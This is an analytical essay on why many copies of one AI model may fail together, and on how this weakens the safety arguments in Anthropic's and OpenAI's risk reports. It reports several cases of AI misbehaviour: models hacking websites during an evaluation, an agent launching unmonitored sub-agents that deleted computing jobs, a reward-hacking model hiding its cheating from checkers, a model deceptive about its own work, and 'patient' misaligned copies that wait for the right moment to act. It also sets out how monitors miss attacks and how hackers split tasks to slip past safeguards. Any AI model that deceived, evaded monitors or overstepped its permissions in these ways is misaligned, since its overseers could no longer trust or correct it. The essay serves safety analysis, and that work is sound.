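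Their analysis, which they call exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiments. They are also inconsistent about one technique, iterated amplification. In their table they list it as having no weakness to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. A count of shared conditions also isn't a correlation, because some conditions are much more likely than others. Still, the analysis gives a reason to doubt that a second company's model will avoid misbehaving just because its weights are different. The studies of shared errors can't settle this, since they mostly measured wrong answers rather than misbehavior.

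### Protections without a second model

A simple device with no learned parts can't share a flaw that training put in the weights. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* describes a monitor outside the learned component that watches for danger and, if it detects any, stops the component or replaces its output with a known safe value. The designers must show that the monitor and the learned component are sufficiently independent. If they do, they can treat the learned component as having no safety role and apply rigorous development to the monitor, which is much easier to check.

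For an AI agent, such a monitor could be a program that blocks payments above a certain amount or connections to any computer that isn't on a list. It would work the same way whether the agent had made a slip, learned a false fact or decided to cheat. But it only works for dangers that a simple rule can recognise, and no simple rule can tell good medical advice from bad. It also needs a safe state to fall back on. Ariane 5's inertial units shut down when they detected an error, which was the wrong response in flight. And if every copy has the same monitor, a mistake in the monitor is a systematic fault too.

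Operators can also limit how many copies a flaw reaches before someone notices it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the potential for harm, starting with simulations. A staged release extends this approach beyond testing by deploying only a few copies at first. Suppose a flaw in a new version makes each copy fail about once in 1,000 days. If the developer deploys 10,000 copies at once, about ten will fail on the first day. If it deploys only 100 for the first three weeks, it can expect about two failures in that time, with an 88 per cent chance of at least one.

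If the flaw shows up only once in 100,000 days of operation, the same trial has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, and the full fleet would then have a failure about every ten days. A staged release therefore works best against flaws that appear fairly often. A longer or larger trial would help, but it would also delay the new version's benefits or expose more people to its faults.

The same approach works for changes in a model's surroundings, such as a new tool or a new source of data. An operator with 10,000 copies could give a tool to 500 of them each day. If the tool makes every copy fail and the operator notices within a day, 500 copies will fail instead of 10,000. If the operator takes three days to notice, 1,500 will fail. The gradual rollout doesn't make a copy less likely to fail when it gets the tool, but it gives people time to withdraw the tool before the other copies get it.

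Some new conditions, such as a date or the news of a war, reach all copies at once, and an operator can't schedule them. For these triggers, it helps to limit what the whole fleet can do, as well as what each copy can do. If each of 10,000 copies may spend up to $1,000 an hour, a shared trigger could cost $10 million in the first hour. A fleet-wide limit of $50,000 an hour would hold the loss to that amount, whatever the trigger, but it would also block legitimate payments on a busy day.

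## Which frontier AI safety arguments rest on the number of copies?

AI companies now publish their reasons for thinking that a model is safe enough to use. Engineers in other industries call a document giving these reasons a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and a safety case is one way to do so.

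Three safety arguments rest on a model having many copies. The first is that most copies will behave well and contain any copy that behaves badly. The second is that so many people use the model that someone would already have found a serious flaw. The third is that small failures will give warning before a large one happens. All three are weaker if the copies fail together.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI argue

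Anthropic's early risk reports rely mostly on claims about the model itself. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes similar claims. According to METR's (2026) review, Anthropic claimed that the model had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic also claimed that the model's limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

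These claims don't depend on how many copies are running. If Opus 4.6 can't carry out a long secret plan, no copy can do so on its own. But if the claim is wrong, it is wrong for every copy, so the other copies don't provide a backup safeguard.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, is more elaborate. It defines misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context", not of the model as a whole (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic calls misalignment pervasive if it occurs over such a broad range of inputs that training or evaluation would be expected to reveal it, and context-dependent if it needs conditions so narrow that these checks could plausibly miss it.

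Anthropic then divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each type it multiplies three factors:

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

and adds up the results. The addition is valid even if every copy fails at once, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Correlation matters inside the factors. A thousand copies acting together may do more than a thousand times the harm of one, and people may be able to prevent a smaller share of it.

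OpenAI's argument relies on layers of protection. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach), monitoring, training for aligned behaviour and other controls. If one layer fails, the others should prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training are built on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and that OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". None of these safeguards depends on most copies being good, but they raise the question of whether the layers would fail independently of one another.

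### Will well-behaved copies contain a bad one?

Neither company's main argument takes this form, though it comes naturally to anyone used to human organisations, where a dishonest accountant usually has several honest colleagues who might notice.

Suppose ten copies work on the same project and each misbehaves on 1 per cent of days. If they misbehave independently, some good copies will almost always be left to stop the others, but if a shared trigger makes them all misbehave at once, none will be left on one day in 100. In both cases 99 per cent of copies behave well on an average day, so a developer can't tell from that figure whether any good copies will be left to stop the others. Good copies may also avoid misbehaving themselves but fail to intervene, as some did in the attack on Hugging Face.

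Even a group in which every copy seems to behave well can do harm. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split harmful tasks into harmless-looking pieces for other Claude agents. An examiner who checked the agents one by one might have found nothing wrong. Anderson concludes that many safety properties don't carry over from individuals to groups. He cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents which each accept correction by people can resist it as a group. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behave less ethically than the same model does alone.

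The first argument therefore needs evidence about groups of copies under a shared trigger. Tests of single copies, however many, don't supply it.

### Would wide use have exposed the flaw?

Anthropic comes closer to the second argument. In the August report, it reasons that Mythos 5 and Model 2 are unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment because its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, never showed it, and Anthropic would have detected it if it had occurred.

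This is a reasonable argument about flaws that appear often and look bad when they do. It depends on the claim that Anthropic would have noticed them, which in turn depends on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The argument therefore has a common cause of failure, since a hundred separate observations of good behaviour would all lose their value if the models had these capabilities.

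The effect can be calculated. Suppose a model is misaligned, it has N copies, and each copy independently has a probability q of being noticed over some period. The chance that people notice at least one is

P(noticed) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With 10,000 copies and a 0.1 per cent chance for each, this is 99.995 per cent. Now suppose there is a probability h that the disposition never shows under observation in any copy. The formula becomes

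P(noticed) = (1 − h) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

and however large N gets, the result can't exceed 1 − h. The table uses q = 0.1 per cent and, as an illustration, h = 30 per cent.

| Copies | Chance of detection if copies are independent | Chance if there is a 30% chance that the disposition never shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 70% |

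Beyond a few thousand copies, the extra ones add almost nothing.

The difference is even larger when a developer draws conclusions from seeing no misbehaviour. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, then runs 10,000 copies and notices nothing. If the copies were independent, that probability should fall to about 1 in 200,000. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the disposition stays hidden in every copy, it should fall only to 3.2 per cent, and almost all of that remaining probability is for a hidden disposition.

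Nobody knows the value of h for a real model, but there are several reasons not to set it at zero. The trigger may not have occurred yet, or the model may recognise when people are watching. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that models are hard to test exhaustively because they accept so many kinds of input, and that a model may behave differently if it has memory, tools or a role to play. Qureshi describes research on conditional misalignment, in which a model passes standard evaluations but still becomes misaligned in response to triggers that evaluators don't know to test, such as a mention of the sea.

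METR (2025) raised a similar doubt in its review of the pilot report on Opus 4, saying that the model could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. That conclusion rests partly on the model's limited capabilities, which are more reliable evidence than a count of uneventful conversations.

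The people monitoring a model can also all miss the same thing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who rate the model's answers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that about 50,000 people had access, and that the setting that disabled them also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. More exchanges would therefore not have made an alarm more likely, and the lack of alarms during those eleven months was not evidence that there had been no misuse. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse, so the harm was probably small.

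In another case, models in an evaluation had open access to the internet 141,006 times when they should not have, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI. This is a case that thezvi raises against Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour. The fault in both cases was in the oversight rather than the weights, but it limits what wide use can reveal in the same way.

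### Repeated attempts in the August report

The most explicit count of trials in the August report is part of Anthropic's case that it could catch misbehaviour inside the company before it became catastrophic. The claim covers reversible harms from known or context-dependent misalignment, apart from models quietly holding back effort across many tasks. It has four steps:

1. A model that takes harmful actions will probably make several attempts.
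2. Many of these attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. Anthropic will probably detect at least one.
4. Once it has detected one, it will probably prevent the catastrophe.

Steps 2 and 3 do have a source of independence, because the monitors examine only a sample of some kinds of traffic. If the sampling is random, each attempt has its own chance of being selected, even when the copies are identical. Anthropic, for example, samples 25 per cent of potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2 per cent of some other traffic. At 25 per cent, the monitor has a 96 per cent chance of examining at least one of 11 attempts. At 0.2 per cent, it takes about 1,500 attempts to reach a 95 per cent chance.

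A monitor can examine an attempt without recognising it, however. The monitors are AI models, and a second stage filters their alerts before people review about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the true alerts. He says this is probably acceptable if it discards them roughly at random. If the filter randomly loses 60 per cent of true alerts, detection takes only about two and a half times as many attempts. If it always discards one kind of alert, no alert of that kind will reach the reviewers, however many attempts there are.

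He also doubts that the dangerous attempts would stand out. Companies already tolerate a lot of mildly misaligned behaviour, and an early attempt at something worse may look much the same. If so, detecting one attempt wouldn't prompt anyone to stop the rest.

Anderson considers the August report generally thoughtful and its assessments of present risk broadly reasonable, but he believes Anthropic underestimates very widespread correlated failures where they would matter most. He expects many of the report's arguments to stop holding as models become more capable, especially if companies train more agents to work in groups.

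The safety cases thezvi criticises rely on the absence of lasting goals. Anthropic's report is less vulnerable on one point because it treats context-dependent misalignment separately. It rates the expected harm from such misalignment as low, though with less confidence than it has about pervasive misalignment. The support for that rating is thin. In thezvi's reading, it is mostly Anthropic's experience so far, which provides little evidence about a trigger that hasn't occurred.

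Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on an earlier Mythos model includes a section on constraints on "the propagation of complex plans and of context-dependent misalignment." These constraints address influence between copies, so they can't prevent a failure that occurs because every copy meets the same trigger in a shared codebase, since that failure doesn't have to spread.

A trigger shared by all copies makes harmful behaviour easier to detect but harder to prevent. Suppose a monitor samples 0.2 per cent of actions at random and recognises every harmful action it samples, and staff then need two hours to stop the agents. A single rogue copy that takes 100 harmful actions an hour will take about 500 before the monitor samples one, and another 200 before staff stop it. After this one incident of about 700 harmful actions, staff can restrict or repair the model and so protect all the other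 copies.

If 10,000 copies start at the same moment, the monitor will sample a harmful action within about two seconds, but the copies will take 2 million harmful actions in the two hours before staff can stop them. This makes step 3 almost certain, while step 4 depends on how fast staff respond and how much of the damage people can undo. Anthropic limits this claim to reversible harms, which helps, but the chain has no step for how many copies might act at once. Anderson's criticism is fair to that extent, though he doesn't show or claim that such a failure is likely today.

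### Do small failures give warning?

The third argument has the best record so far. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release, which makes sense if problems tend to appear early. This happened with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the company scrapped the model's release because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

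Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the runs covered several models, so 8 per cent is not the rate for Mythos 5 alone. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic wrote that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", and made the change as a precaution.

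The same post describes a failure that people discovered by luck. An agent at Anthropic started several sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and no monitoring covered them. People found out only because one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check. If the sub-agent had done something less conspicuous, people might not have noticed.

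The main objection to relying on warnings is the "first critical try" argument. It starts from the patient disposition that Hubinger described, in which misaligned copies behave well until they are likely to succeed. Success becomes likely for many copies at about the same time, and because they have the same weights, they tend to reach the same conclusion. People therefore get one trial of how the model behaves when it could win, rather than thousands, and they may not be able to recover from it.

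Thezvi draws a parallel with people who have a move that they can make only once and that would reveal who they are. They often wait until they are about to lose the chance or have overwhelming evidence that it will work. He expects a model to start using a dangerous strategy well after it first becomes able to, which would make the change look sudden. Anthropic lists a related worry in the August report, that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.

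A narrow trigger that reaches many copies at once would also produce a single large trial with no small ones before it. The patient disposition adds a reason for the trigger to come when people are least able to respond.

Those who expect gradual or inconsistent failures reply that waiting for the right moment is very hard to do perfectly, because every copy has to judge correctly, on every occasion, that it is too early to act. Critics of Hubinger's forecast similarly predicted that early deceptive models would be clumsy. Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more between runs on longer tasks, which also suggests that long schemes would go wrong in different ways in different copies. Anthropic argues that current models are not capable of a catastrophic attempt because so many things would have to go right.

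If the mistakes are independent, having many copies again helps a developer detect misalignment. Suppose a misaligned copy makes a noticeable slip once in a million days. A fleet of 10,000 copies would then produce one about every 100 days. A developer who initially put the probability of misalignment at 10 per cent and saw no slips for a year could lower it to about 0.3 per cent.

But the developer doesn't know which kind of disposition to look for. If the same 10 per cent is split evenly between a disposition that slips at this rate and one that never slips, a quiet year lowers the total suspicion to 5.4 per cent. The year nearly rules out the first disposition but leaves the second about as likely as before. The remaining suspicion therefore depends on how likely a disposition that never slips was to begin with, which the number of copies does not affect.

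An experiment Anthropic describes in the August report offers evidence for both sides. Researchers took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to seek high scores by any means. As thezvi recounts, the model cheated often but not consistently, and sometimes declined to cheat without a good reason. Such irregularity would reveal a disposition. However, the model cheated significantly less when its instructions described the task as a test for cheating, often reasoning that the test called for restraint. When the instructions warned that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating. In situations with no notion of a score or a grader, it looked fairly well aligned.

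So a disposition can be inconsistent from run to run and still show up less in every copy when someone tests for it. Anthropic created this one deliberately, so it is weak evidence about how often such dispositions arise on their own. It does weaken the reply that inconsistency would expose the disposition, because someone has to be watching when a slip happens, and slips may be least frequent then.

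Acting on the warnings can also change which failures remain. Anderson argues that any process that removes groups of misbehaving agents favours the persistent and covert ones. Likewise, if developers train a model against each failure they notice but the failing behaviour still earns high scores, the model may learn to do it less visibly. Fewer observed small failures could then mean either that the model has improved or that its failures have become harder to see.

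On present evidence, the gradual view describes current models better, because their misbehaviour has been frequent, often clumsy and in many cases written out in their own reasoning. That is a reason to treat small failures as valuable and investigate every one, but not to treat their absence in a later model as a sign of safety, as the third argument would require.

### What a sound argument must add

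Anyone making an argument that counts copies, attempts or layers has to name a source of independence outside what these share. Random sampling by a monitor is one such source, if the model can't influence or predict what gets sampled. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some agentic use in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. Attempts aimed at those gaps would not have independent chances of detection. Using a different model as the monitor is another source of independence. Anderson recommends a model from a different family and says this is unusual. Anthropic's monitors are older Claude models, so they have different weights from Mythos 5 but a similar history.

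The same requirement applies to OpenAI's layers, which protect much less if one cause can defeat them all. OpenAI identifies one possible link between layers. Monitoring works better if a model writes down its intention to cheat, so a change in the model's disposition could weaken the alignment and monitoring layers together.

The argument also needs evidence that the safeguards fail independently, which low failure rates for each one don't provide. Testers could measure how often the safeguards fail on the same case by planting many kinds of misbehaviour and recording which ones every safeguard misses. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 different cases without a shared miss to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that shared misses occur in under 1 per cent of similar cases. Three hundred variations on one trick would provide little more evidence than a single case. Outsiders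 can help find new kinds. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several weaknesses that were new to the company, some of which it has since fixed.

Since no test will find every shared cause, the argument finally needs a bound on simultaneous failure. In the earlier example the bound is

copies that one trigger can reach × harmful actions per copy per hour × hours until people can stop them

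which is 10,000 × 100 × 2, or 2 million actions. A developer can reduce each factor without knowing what the trigger is or whether the model is misaligned. Khlaaf argues for this order of work in general, since an assessment of safety should begin with the harm that a system could do, however good its intentions seem. Fewer copies could share one environment, and each could have a lower limit on what it may do in an hour. OpenAI's September guidelines include a measure that shortens the third factor, an alert that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the affected training run.

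The calculation has to include unmonitored copies, such as the sub-agents on Anthropic's cluster. How soon people can stop these copies may depend on when somebody happens to notice the damage.
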